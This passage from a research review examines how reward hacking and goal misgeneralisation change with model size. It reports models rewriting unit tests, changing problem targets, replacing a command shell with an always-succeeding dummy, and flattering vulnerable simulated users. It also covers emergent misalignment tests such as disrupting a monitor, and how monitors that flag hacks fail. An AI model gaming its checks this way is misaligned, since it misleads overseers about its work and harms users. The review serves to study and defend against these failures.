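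Strong students often recovered a substantial share of the performance gap on standard language tasks, but they did worst on reward modelling. When a weak model labelled comparisons of ChatGPT responses, the strong reward model usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and rarely more than 20 per cent. For example, if the weak model were right on 60 per cent of comparisons and a fully supervised strong model on 75 per cent, recovering 10 per cent of the gap would bring the weakly supervised strong model to 61.5 per cent. These experiments measured the accuracy of the reward models but did not train policies on them, so the results leave out errors that would emerge when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

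Comparisons from weak models can still be useful if the difference within each pair is reliable. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng et al., 2025) paired a 3B model's responses with those of a 1.5B model and always treated the 3B model's as better. An 8B model trained on these pairs matched one trained with far stronger supervisors. The 8B model learned from the direction of improvement within each pair, much as in policy-shift transfer, so neither response had to be good.

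In the most direct test of a small judge with a larger policy, Ono and colleagues trained a 6.9B policy against a reward model built from a 1B model. Ordinary RL raised the policy's win rate against human-written reference summaries from 46.4 to 87.3 per cent, so the sevenfold difference in size evidently did not prevent improvement on this task. The experiment was a single run, and GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the labels and judged the results.

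### Refreshing the judge during training

If a reward model fails because the policy has moved outside the reward model's training data, developers can retrain it on new data from the current policy. Gao and colleagues calculate from their RL formula that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, and retraining the reward model before each one, would raise the gold score by $\beta d \log k$. For the smaller reward model in the table above, four stages would raise the score at distance 10.3 from 0.34 to 3.2. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same after each retraining and that the distances of the stages add up. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

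Real gains are smaller but still large. When Ono and colleagues retrained the 1B reward model after every 100,000 training samples in the summarisation task, the 1B policy's final win rate rose from 21.0 to 57.6 per cent.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studied how much expert effort this takes. The judge was a copy of the policy model, and a stronger model stood in for the human expert. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. The table gives the share of those gains that training on the small judge recovered.

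| Small judge | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Given only the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Given rubrics based on expert feedback | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's written gradings | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer expert samples | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| The same, with more data | 100%, with 3 times fewer | – |

Rubrics helped only the weaker judge. After the first round of training against a rubric, new rubrics no longer improved the stories much, and Ye and Benton found it hard to reverse overoptimisation once it had set in. The written feedback mattered as much as how recent it was. Training against a judge that had learned only the expert's numerical scores, from as much data as the most expensive fine-tuned version, led to overoptimisation within 200 steps of every update.

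Ye and Benton also tried to predict a judge's usefulness before RL. If each update changes a response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the judge, the expert's average score changes by approximately

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(y)\, A_{\text{judge}}(y)\big]$$

so a positive correlation between the two means that the first step should help. Estimating it cleanly took on the order of a thousand expert gradings. Among similar judges, those with higher correlations generally did better, but the correlation fell during training, and the expert's score sometimes dropped even while it was positive. A good correlation on a small policy's first responses is thus a reason to start a run, and poor grounds for leaving it unattended. With only one or two runs per method, the exact percentages are also uncertain.

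Huang, Xia and colleagues tried to update the reward model without new expert labels. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's internal activations for each response as well as the text. After every policy update, R2M trains a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group, using the reward model's own scores as labels. A further term in the loss spreads the scores apart. On the dialogue benchmark, adding R2M to GRPO raised the length-corrected win rate of an 8B Llama policy from 29.5 to 35.6 per cent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3 to 78.6 per cent.

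It is surprising that a reward model can improve by training on its own scores, but the policy's activations seem to explain the gain. In summarisation, R2M raised the win rate from 75.2 to 81.0 per cent, while updating only the reward model's final layer, without the activations, lowered it to 67.0. The risk is that the top-scoring response in a group exploits a flaw in the reward model, in which case the update raises that response's score further. R2M is also hard to certify on a small model, because the updated reward model depends on the activations of the policy it was trained with. A larger policy would therefore end up with a different reward model from the one tested. In the dialogue runs, moreover, the reward model had 8 billion parameters and was never smaller than the policy.

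### Discounting fragile scores

Ono and colleagues leave the reward model alone and change how much the policy trusts each score. An advantage with the wrong sign does the most direct damage, since it reverses the update. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}, \qquad \text{weight}_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}$$

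Here $h_j$ is the reward model's internal representation of response $j$, and $\bar h$ is the average over the group. If $\epsilon$ = 0.1 and a response is at distance 2 from that average, an advantage of 0.6 gives $\Delta_j$ = 0.3, and the response keeps two thirds of its weight. An advantage of 0.1 instead gives $\Delta_j$ = 0.05 and a weight of −1, so training pushes the response in the opposite direction.

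These are the win rates against reference responses, in per cent.

| Policy and task | Before RL | Ordinary RL | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instructions | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 |

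SignCert-PO beat ordinary RL and three rival methods in five of the six settings. In the sixth, a method that keeps the policy close to familiar responses reached 78.3 per cent. The 39-point gain for the 1B model overstates the benefit, because ordinary RL had reached 55.8 per cent before it collapsed, and stopping training at the right moment would have kept most of that. Ordinary RL also reached 63.3 per cent with five times as many comparisons.

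Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate. Developers who have only the small judge can't do that, and they can't rely on the judge's own scores, which kept rising under ordinary RL while the gold score collapsed. They would need some independent grades of the target's responses to choose $\epsilon$, just as they would to choose a stopping point.

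## Cases in which the larger model departs from the small one

A proxy model may satisfy a reward honestly while a larger model trained on the same reward fails in one of two ways. The larger model may hack the reward, for example by writing programs that look up the expected answers to the unit tests. A careful reader of its training rollouts can find this failure. Or the larger model may earn the reward honestly throughout training but learn a different goal that happened to match the intended one there. The rollouts don't reveal this failure, because every rollout is good, and it appears only when the model faces a situation that training didn't include.

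### Sudden changes as networks grow

Early evidence that larger policies hack rewards that smaller ones satisfy came from simulations with small neural networks. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine faulty rewards for four tasks: controlling self-driving cars, setting a city's COVID-19 restrictions, dosing insulin for a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the policies' parameter counts by factors of 100 to 10,000, and on some tasks they also varied training length, action precision and observation quality.

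Larger networks did worse on the intended objective under five of the nine rewards. Under four of those five, performance dropped suddenly at a certain size, and behaviour changed at the same point. One traffic task had the same flaw as the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues: it rewarded average speed instead of short journeys. Smaller networks let cars merge from the ramp, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly, whereas larger ones blocked the ramp. Because most vehicles were already on the motorway, this raised the average speed even though the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

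In the COVID-19 task, the training reward left out the political cost of restrictions. The larger network imposed them earlier than the smaller one, before the public could see any sign of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger network scored very well on every measure in the reward. The insulin task had no sudden change. Larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin, and the researchers estimated that the treatment cost more than the hospital visits it prevented.

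Increasing network size did no harm under the other four rewards. One Riverraid reward encouraged the plane to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the intended objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints, so both the reward and the game score rose. Under the other Riverraid reward, which penalised jerky movement too lightly, the intended score rose at first and then fell as training continued. A developer who checked several sizes but trained each one briefly would have missed this decline.

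Pan and colleagues also tested whether a trusted smaller network could help detect a bad larger one. They compared the two networks' action probabilities at each step as the larger policy ran, and treated a large distance as a warning. One measure of distance gave a bad policy a higher score than a good one 88.9 per cent of the time in a traffic task but only 45.2 per cent of the time in the COVID-19 task, where guessing would give 50. Another reached 88.1 per cent for COVID-19 but only 57.1 per cent in a different traffic task. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, so these figures are rough. A large distance also doesn't show whether the larger policy is hacking or is better than the small one.

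### Opposite effects of size in similar tasks

The effect of a language model's size can reverse between tasks that look similar. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three simulated environments. In Therapy Talk, the model is a life coach for people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, it is a general assistant, and the user is thinking about doing something harmful for the first time. In Political Question-Answer, users ask about politics, and the intended objective is a balanced answer.

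Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the training reward by predicting how satisfied the user would be. Half of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that they preferred answers that would harm them in the long run. Feedback from the other half roughly matched the intended objective. One gameable user, an aspiring fashion model, asked about taking up smoking to stay thin. The chatbot called the idea smart and ended with "Go for it!" When a stressed new parent asked about smoking to relax, the same chatbot suggested relaxation techniques and a talk with a healthcare provider.

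A separate judge, GPT-4.1 mini, scored responses from 1 to 10 for harmful exploitation. The main measure was the largest gap between the scores for gameable and other users during 300 training steps. The table gives the Spearman correlation of that gap with model size and with a general capability score.

| Environment | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with size | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
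| Therapy Talk | Encouraging an existing harmful habit | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| Action Advice | Encouraging a first harmful step | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political Question-Answer | Echoing the user's politics | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Larger models were safer in Therapy Talk and more harmful in the other two environments. The figure of −0.84 may be somewhat too strong, because it lies at the edge of its bootstrap interval (−0.84 to −0.58). The measure can also miss harm, since a model that encouraged every user to smoke would have a gap of zero. Small models may therefore look safe in Action Advice partly because they can't distinguish users who want encouragement from those who don't.

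Results from the five sizes of Qwen1.5 show that a short trial could be misleading. In Therapy Talk, the 4B model's gap stayed flat for the first half of training, then rose sharply and ended above those of the 0.5B and 1.8B models. A 150-step trial would have found nothing wrong with it. Its first responses would not have revealed the problem either, since the 4B, 7B and 14B models all started with a gap of zero. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest, only as a possibility, that safety training restrained the 4B model until RL overcame it, after which the model's greater ability made it more effective at exploitation than the smaller models.

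To explain the reversal, the researchers changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. They first described the chatbot as a therapist, which alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Next, they told the chatbot that gameable users were vulnerable and easily swayed. This moved the correlation slightly further, but the results varied a lot. Finally, they drew all the users' messages from the same pool, so that the chatbot could no longer identify gameable users by their approval-seeking tone. The correlations then came close to those in Therapy Talk.

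Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit sign of danger, but they are also better at detecting and exploiting an unspoken wish for approval. Because the changes were cumulative, the experiment doesn't show what the last change would have done alone.

The protection in Therapy Talk came from safety training, not size. Eshuijs and colleagues trained two 7B base models that had not been through chat or safety training, and both exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models. A base model is therefore a poor proxy for a chat model here, even at the same size.

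That protection probably also depends on the RL algorithm. GRPO compared five responses to each prompt, so it could reinforce only behaviour that the model produced fairly often. Williams and colleagues, who designed the original environments, collected 160 conversations at a time and trained on the 10 best and 10 worst. A rare harmful reply is much more likely to enter training that way.

Existing safety benchmarks were little help in predicting which models would exploit users, except for a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Models with safer scores on that test exploited users less in Action Advice (a correlation of −0.87), but the scores were not significantly related to exploitation in Therapy Talk.

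All of these results come from simulated users. The three researchers rated 150 responses themselves, and the GPT-4.1 mini judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. The judge that supplied the reward is less well validated, because Eshuijs and colleagues checked it only against a second language model, and the two agreed poorly. Real users might reward different behaviour, which could change the correlations. The direction of the size effect in any particular product is therefore unknown, but the experiment does show that it can't be inferred from a result in another environment.

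### Runs that change only the size

Correlations across 11 models can't isolate the effect of size, because a Gemma model and a Llama model also differ in many other ways. Training models of several sizes from one family on the same reward would be a cleaner test.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* reports that larger Qwen3-VL models hacked their reward less often than smaller ones. The models were trained to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The simplest reward checked the form of the response and strongly favoured refusal. A much larger model judged whether each response was a hack, typically a refusal to answer a harmless question. Under the simplest reward, the hack rate fell from 42.6 per cent at 2B to 18.3 per cent at 32B. A better reward, which also compared responses with reference answers, lowered the rate at every size.

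The larger models were safer only relative to the smaller ones. Under the simplest reward, the 32B model's response was worse after RL than before it in 54.9 per cent of comparisons. The better reward raised average quality at every size, but 26.4 per cent of the 32B model's responses still got worse.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found no effect of policy size on reward hacking. It trained policies of three sizes using a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, which checked responses against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger models then examined the criteria for which each policy had newly earned credit. At the first checkpoint, about 39 per cent of that credit was undeserved, and the share rose by about 25 points during training at all three sizes. Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a larger policy exploited a reward model no faster than a smaller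 one.

| Task and reward | Model sizes | Change in hacking with size |
|---|---|---|
| Image questions, reward favouring refusal | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B | 42.6 → 33.2 → 19.1 → 18.3% |
| Image questions, reward that also checks answers | 2B, 4B, 8B, 32B | 25.5 → 16.6 → 14.5 → 11.9% |
| Open-ended answers, weak grader | Three sizes | About the same rise at each size |

How hard a hack is to carry out may explain why the effect of model size varies between tasks. Any model can refuse a question, so a larger model has no advantage at that hack, but it is better at the honest alternative, understanding the image. Getting undeserved credit from a careless grader may also take no special skill. In Action Advice, however, exploitation depends on reading a user's tone, which larger models seem to do better. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by varying a hack's difficulty while holding everything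 else fixed, and a handful of comparisons can't establish it. It still gives developers a reason to worry most about hacks that their proxy model is too weak to carry out.

The safer choice of algorithm can also change with model size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* included a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted 1 point for anything else. DAPO, a modified version of GRPO, produced hacks in 67.2 per cent of responses at 2B and 45.5 per cent at 8B. GRPO stayed between 48 and 53 per cent at the sizes tested. A developer who compared the two at 2B would have chosen GRPO for safety, but at 8B GRPO no longer had the lower rate.

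Hacking can still be predictable despite these differences. *SimHack* (2026) learns from a set of reference runs how hacking develops, then simulates a new run before any RL takes place. When the new run used a different model size, number of rollouts, learning rate or order of prompts, the simulation still captured the shift in when hacking began and ranked the runs correctly. The paper presents the method as a way to compare the risk of different set-ups, not as an exact substitute for training. It is the most direct evidence that information about hacking can carry over between model sizes, but the method relies on reference runs that contain hacking, so a proxy run with no hacks would tell it little.

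### Differences between families

A smaller model from one family can be more likely to hack than a larger one from another. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of deliberate loophole, such as a checker that computes the right answers from inputs the submitted program can alter. The researchers first ran RL on Qwen3 models, mainly the 8B and 14B versions. Unless the prompt asked for hacks, the models learned them very slowly or not at all. Some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the weak tests missed.

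The team then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 kinds of loophole and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B each exploited about 35 per cent of the new loopholes. Without that request, GPT-OSS-20B still exploited about 25 per cent, while Qwen3-32B fell below 5 per cent. The two models were about equally able to hack but differed in how readily they did it unprompted. Finding few hacks in a Qwen3 proxy would therefore have given little evidence of how a GPT-OSS target would behave, even one with fewer parameters.

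Qwen3-4B failed to find many kinds of hack, and its honest programs often broke on edge cases, so EleutherAI dropped it from further study. A 4B proxy would have passed such a trial largely because it lacked the ability to find the hacks.

The amount of RL also matters, even when model size is fixed. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested finished models on eight tasks where a model could score well by unintended means. In one, a customer-service agent has to send every customer a link for rating the conversation, but it can protect its rating by not sending the link to angry customers. In another, one of the unit tests for a program is wrong, so only a program that gives a wrong answer can pass them all.

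Four of the comparisons paired an open model with a version trained by RL for reasoning. In every pair, the trained version exploited the tasks more often, by 32 to 170 per cent in relative terms. The increase averaged 301 per cent on coding tasks and 43 per cent on the others. Part of the increase reflects ability, because some models without the RL training couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a similar comparison from a different benchmark, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited 0.6 per cent of tasks and R1-Zero, its RL-trained relative, exploited 13.9 per cent.

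Developers had not trained the models on these tasks, so exploitation seems to spread beyond the rewards that first encouraged it. This complicates any comparison between sizes. If a proxy model has had 500 steps of RL and the target has already had a long reasoning run, a difference in their hack rates may have little to do with their size.

The length of a model's reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both high and low reasoning effort exploited the tasks more at high effort, but in three cases the error bars overlapped. Unusually, the two Claude models exploited tasks at least as often with no reasoning as at high effort.

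### A different goal from the same reward

A larger model can also go wrong when the reward is accurate on every training example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

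Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent that fell into a pit would have a different and usually less dangerous problem, because it would no longer be competent.

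The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behaviour. Let $\tau$ be a record of what the agent did in the new setting. The probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ assumes that the agent was pursuing some reward, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ assumes that it was following a rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

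$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Both probabilities average over many possible rewards or rules, so researchers can compute them only in very simple environments. In practice, they look for a plausible alternative goal that fits the behaviour.

Such goals need not involve position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. In another maze, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they became plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

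More varied training helps. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a test level.

These experiments show why a small model's good record is weak evidence about a larger model's goal. Langosco and colleagues expect which goal a model learns to depend on which features are easiest for it to learn, and that may change with size. None of the experiments varied the size of the network, so they don't show that larger models are more likely to learn the wrong goal.

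In the coding case, suppose that every training problem fully describes the program and that the tests check exactly what the description specifies. A model that follows the description then earns the same reward as one that aims to pass the tests. The proxy could learn to follow the description while the target learns to aim for passing tests, and neither training run would reveal the difference. The task with one wrong unit test would reveal it, because the two goals require different programs there.

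### From reward hacking to wider misalignment

The two failures can also combine if a model that learns to hack starts to misbehave more broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a case in November 2025. They trained models in coding environments from the company's real RL runs, and the models that learned to hack those environments also behaved badly in unrelated tests. The researchers had told the models about the hacks beforehand, some through descriptions in the prompt and others through training on synthetic documents.

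In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, using open models because they did not have Anthropic's models or environments. They used Olmo (7B and 32B) and GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) on a set of programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. When the models knew about the hacks only from synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

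The wider misalignment was much less consistent than the hacking. The table compares the two Olmo sizes in runs without a KL penalty. The overall score combines several tests, two of which are also shown separately. One checks whether the model disrupts a system that monitors it, and the other whether it frames a colleague. Paired figures come from two random seeds.

| Source of knowledge about hacks | Model | Overall score | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
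|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Prompt | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 7% | 27% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B | 12.8%, 10.0% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B | 6.3%, 5.7% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

The larger model was more misaligned when it learned about the hacks from the prompt and less misaligned when it learned about them from documents. Each row has only one or two runs, so the reversal may be partly chance. The 7B model also drifted slightly towards misalignment in a control run with the loopholes closed, so hacking may not account for its whole score. Hacking hardly increased misalignment in GPT-OSS-120B's prompted runs.

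Size made a clearer difference before RL began. Training on the synthetic documents alone significantly raised misalignment scores for the larger model in each family, but not for the smaller one. A trial on Olmo 7B or GPT-OSS-20B would therefore not have revealed that the larger models entered RL with raised scores. This difference arose before any reward was used, so it doesn't show that the two sizes learn different goals from the same reward.

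Later runs on Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b used neither hints nor documents, and the models found the loopholes themselves in a wider range of software tasks. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat, and once replaced the system's command shell with a dummy program that always reported success. Both models also hacked more often in some new environments. Yet they scored close to zero on almost all misalignment tests, even after training with a prompt that described hacking as evil. Both did become broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning of the kind that had caused the problem in earlier research. The results fit two possible explanations. Varied hacks may teach a collection of separate tricks instead of a general disposition, or the documents in the earlier experiments may have tied hacking to a malicious character.

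Hacking and misalignment did rise together in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, which trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. One hack returned a special object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the rate on the incomplete tests reached 0.86. At each checkpoint, the researchers questioned the model about a fixed set of hacks and scored how often it could tell that a program was wrong, predict that the incomplete tests would accept it and explain why. This score accounted for 77 per cent of the variation between checkpoints in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, and it started to rise about 45 steps before the misaligned answers did. Both quantities grew during training,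 so the link may not be causal.

When the researchers replaced the faulty tests with the complete ones, the share of programs that were hacks fell from 40 per cent to 3 per cent, but the same score barely changed, and the model could still explain the loopholes as well as before. After 80 steps the researchers brought the faulty tests back, and within 22 steps a quarter of the model's programs were hacks again, a level that had taken 164 steps to reach the first time. A target model whose earlier training included loopholes that developers have since closed could therefore start hacking a new reward much sooner than a proxy model without that history.

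## Testing a reward before the large run, step by step

Developers who want to train a large model on a new reward can gather evidence in six steps, ending with a short run on the target model. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure separately, and the rest is inference. The example throughout is the pass-rate reward for code, and all its figures are invented. The target is a 7B model, and the planned run has 1,500 training steps of 256 programs each, or 384,000 programs in total.

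### Step 1: Write down the claim

The developers first decide which of the three claims they need: learnability, transfer or resistance to hacking. They then give the claim a number that a result could contradict, which takes an afternoon. This step is mostly good sense, but recording predictions before training has a precedent. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which loophole the policy would exploit first in each of ten RL runs. They named the right loophole in nine runs, and in all nine the hacking began within the range of steps they had predicted.

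Passing this step means only that the claim is testable. The danger is that developers will later rely on a different claim from the one the trial supports.

In the example, the developers write down three claims. RL should raise the share of problems a proxy solves, as judged by hidden tests, by at least 5 percentage points. Transferring the proxy's policy shift to the 7B model should raise that model's share by at least 3 points. After 1,500 steps of direct RL, the 7B model should special-case the tests in fewer than 1 per cent of its programs.

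### Step 2: Build a separate measure of success

You can't detect a reward's faults from the training reward alone. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO raised the share of responses that a flawed verifier accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 per cent, while the share of correct responses fell from 30.5 to 2.2 per cent. Each run used only 320 responses. Accuracy fell so quickly partly because more than half of the starting model's responses were already reward hacks.

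In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an environment where the true score is exact and takes almost no compute to calculate. The model receives a few numbers and must use each one once, with basic arithmetic, to reach a target. It gets two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both. The training reward is 1 if the returned test passes, plus a small amount for correct formatting. The true score, which training never uses, checks the answer against the original numbers and target. A response is a hack if it passes the returned test but fails the original problem.

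One problem is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. A 3B model failed to find a solution, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. A 7B model rewrote the test to accept anything.

Ordinary programming tasks have no exact check of this kind. Hidden tests help, but a program that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones may just have a bug. Khalifa and colleagues used a language model as a monitor to tell bugs from hacks on other coding problems. Its agreement with human labels was between 0.60 and 0.81, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer would therefore want to use hidden tests, check automatically for tampering and have people read some of the programs.

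The published evidence for this step is strong. The step mainly takes people's time, since the experiments with *Countdown-Code* needed only two A40 GPUs for at most 60 hours each. A pass means that the measure catches the failures its builders have tried it on. A pass can still mislead if the hidden tests miss the same failures as the training tests, which is likely if the same program generated both.

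In the example, two engineers spend a week writing hidden tests without looking at the originals. They then plant 50 known hacks among ordinary programs, and the combined measure catches 45 of them, or 90 per cent.

### Step 3: Train at three or more sizes

With two model sizes, a developer can't tell a gradual trend from a sudden jump. Three sizes are a practical minimum, though no experiment has established that number. The models should come from the target's family and share its earlier training, because hacking can reverse direction as models get larger, and the direction may depend on that training.

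In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues applied RL directly to eight models of 3B to 8B parameters. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack the reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not. In another experiment, they first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks, which remained because the filter kept every solution that passed its test. After this fine-tuning, RL raised the 7B model's hack rate above 96 per cent. A trial without the fine-tuning would have made the 7B model look safe.

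All of the 3B model's hacks changed the problem, while nearly all of the 7B model's hacks altered the test. A detector designed around the smaller model's hacks would therefore have missed almost all of the larger model's. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size, because training updated all the parameters of the 3B models but only a small added set in the 7B ones.

*SimHack* showed that small runs can also help to forecast when hacking will take over in a larger model. Its simulator learned from ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B and predicted when at least half of a Qwen3-4B model's responses would be hacks. Across eight untried training set-ups, the typical error was 11.3 per cent, compared with 23.5 per cent for a prediction from five real runs of the 4B model. Both methods had zero error on one set-up, probably because hacking never became dominant before training ended. The simulator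 also helped to choose four orderings of the training problems. In real runs, these delayed hacking by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four simpler orderings.

The ten small runs took about 133 A100 GPU-hours, and a single 4B run takes about 49. The simulator also needs the 4B model's initial hack rate on each problem. To measure these rates, the researchers sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, about a million in total and roughly twenty times as many as an average 4B training run generates. The method therefore saves compute mainly when developers want to compare many set-ups for the same model and problems.

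Repeating runs matters as much as testing more model sizes. If each run has a one-in-three chance of finding a hack, three runs will all miss it about 30 per cent of the time. A pass at this step means that the proxies learned something from the reward and that no alarming pattern appeared up to the largest size tested. The pass would be false if the hack needed an ability that only the target model has.

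### Trying out repairs on the small model

A proxy that hacks is useful for testing repairs. In one benchmark, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on the 992 programming problems that *SimHack* later used. The prompt stated that run_tests() would grade the program but not that the model could replace this function with its own. Before RL, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 per cent of responses. In every run with the loophole open, the model discovered it within about 80 to 100 steps, and the trained models hacked in about 79 per cent of test responses. In another 14 per cent, they solved the problem correctly but also supplied their own test function.

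The researchers then compared two ways of using a monitor that flags hacks. A penalty lowers the reward for a flagged response, while screening removes the response from training. They ran each combination three times.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | About 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks |
| Detector reading the model's internal activations | 0% hacks | One of three runs learned to hack |
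| Language-model judge | Some protection, but weaker learning | Two of three runs learned to hack |

With a perfect monitor, both methods also produced better programs than training without the loophole. Hacking still rose slightly under screening, because responses that solved the problem and also replaced the test function stayed in training.

A simulated monitor with 90 per cent accuracy was less reliable. Even with a penalty, one of its three runs learned to hack, and the average hack rate was 15 per cent. The arithmetic explains why. A flagged hack still earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and a missed one earned 3.5, so with one hack in ten missed, the average was

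$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An honest but wrong program earned only 0.5, so hacking still earned more. The researchers calculate that a larger penalty, giving flagged hacks −0.5, would bring the average for all hacks down to −0.1. It would also punish honest programs more severely when the monitor flagged them by mistake.

Khalifa and colleagues got the best results by removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data before RL. The 7B model's hack rate then stayed near zero throughout RL, and the model solved about 78 per cent of problems, more than with any other repair. A stern instruction not to tamper with the test also reduced hacking, but the share of problems solved fell to zero. Both sets of experiments used small models, so they don't show whether these promising repairs would work on a much larger one.

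In the example, the developers train three proxies with three random seeds each.

| Proxy (invented figures) | Average gain on hidden tests | Hacks at the end of each run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3 points | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.1% |
| 1.5B | 7 points | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2% |
| 3B | 9 points | 0.3%, 0.4%, 6.1% |

The 3B model's average of 2.3 per cent hides one run that learned to open the test files and copy the expected answers. The developers move the tests to a separate machine and repeat the 3B runs. The hack rates are now 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 per cent, with the same gain as before. The developers also transfer the policy shift from one of the new runs to the 7B model, whose score on the hidden tests rises by 4 points. The reward has met the thresholds for learnability and transfer.

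### Step 4: Inspect the target's highest-scoring samples

Next, the developers sample many programs from the untrained target, score them with the training reward and read the best-scoring ones. Hacks that already appear among these are the most likely to spread during training.

Lyu and colleagues tested a version of this idea with language models that judged answers to mathematics problems. Such judges sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers calculated an exposure before RL:

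$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that show the pattern, and $a$ is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded hacks of that kind in the first step.

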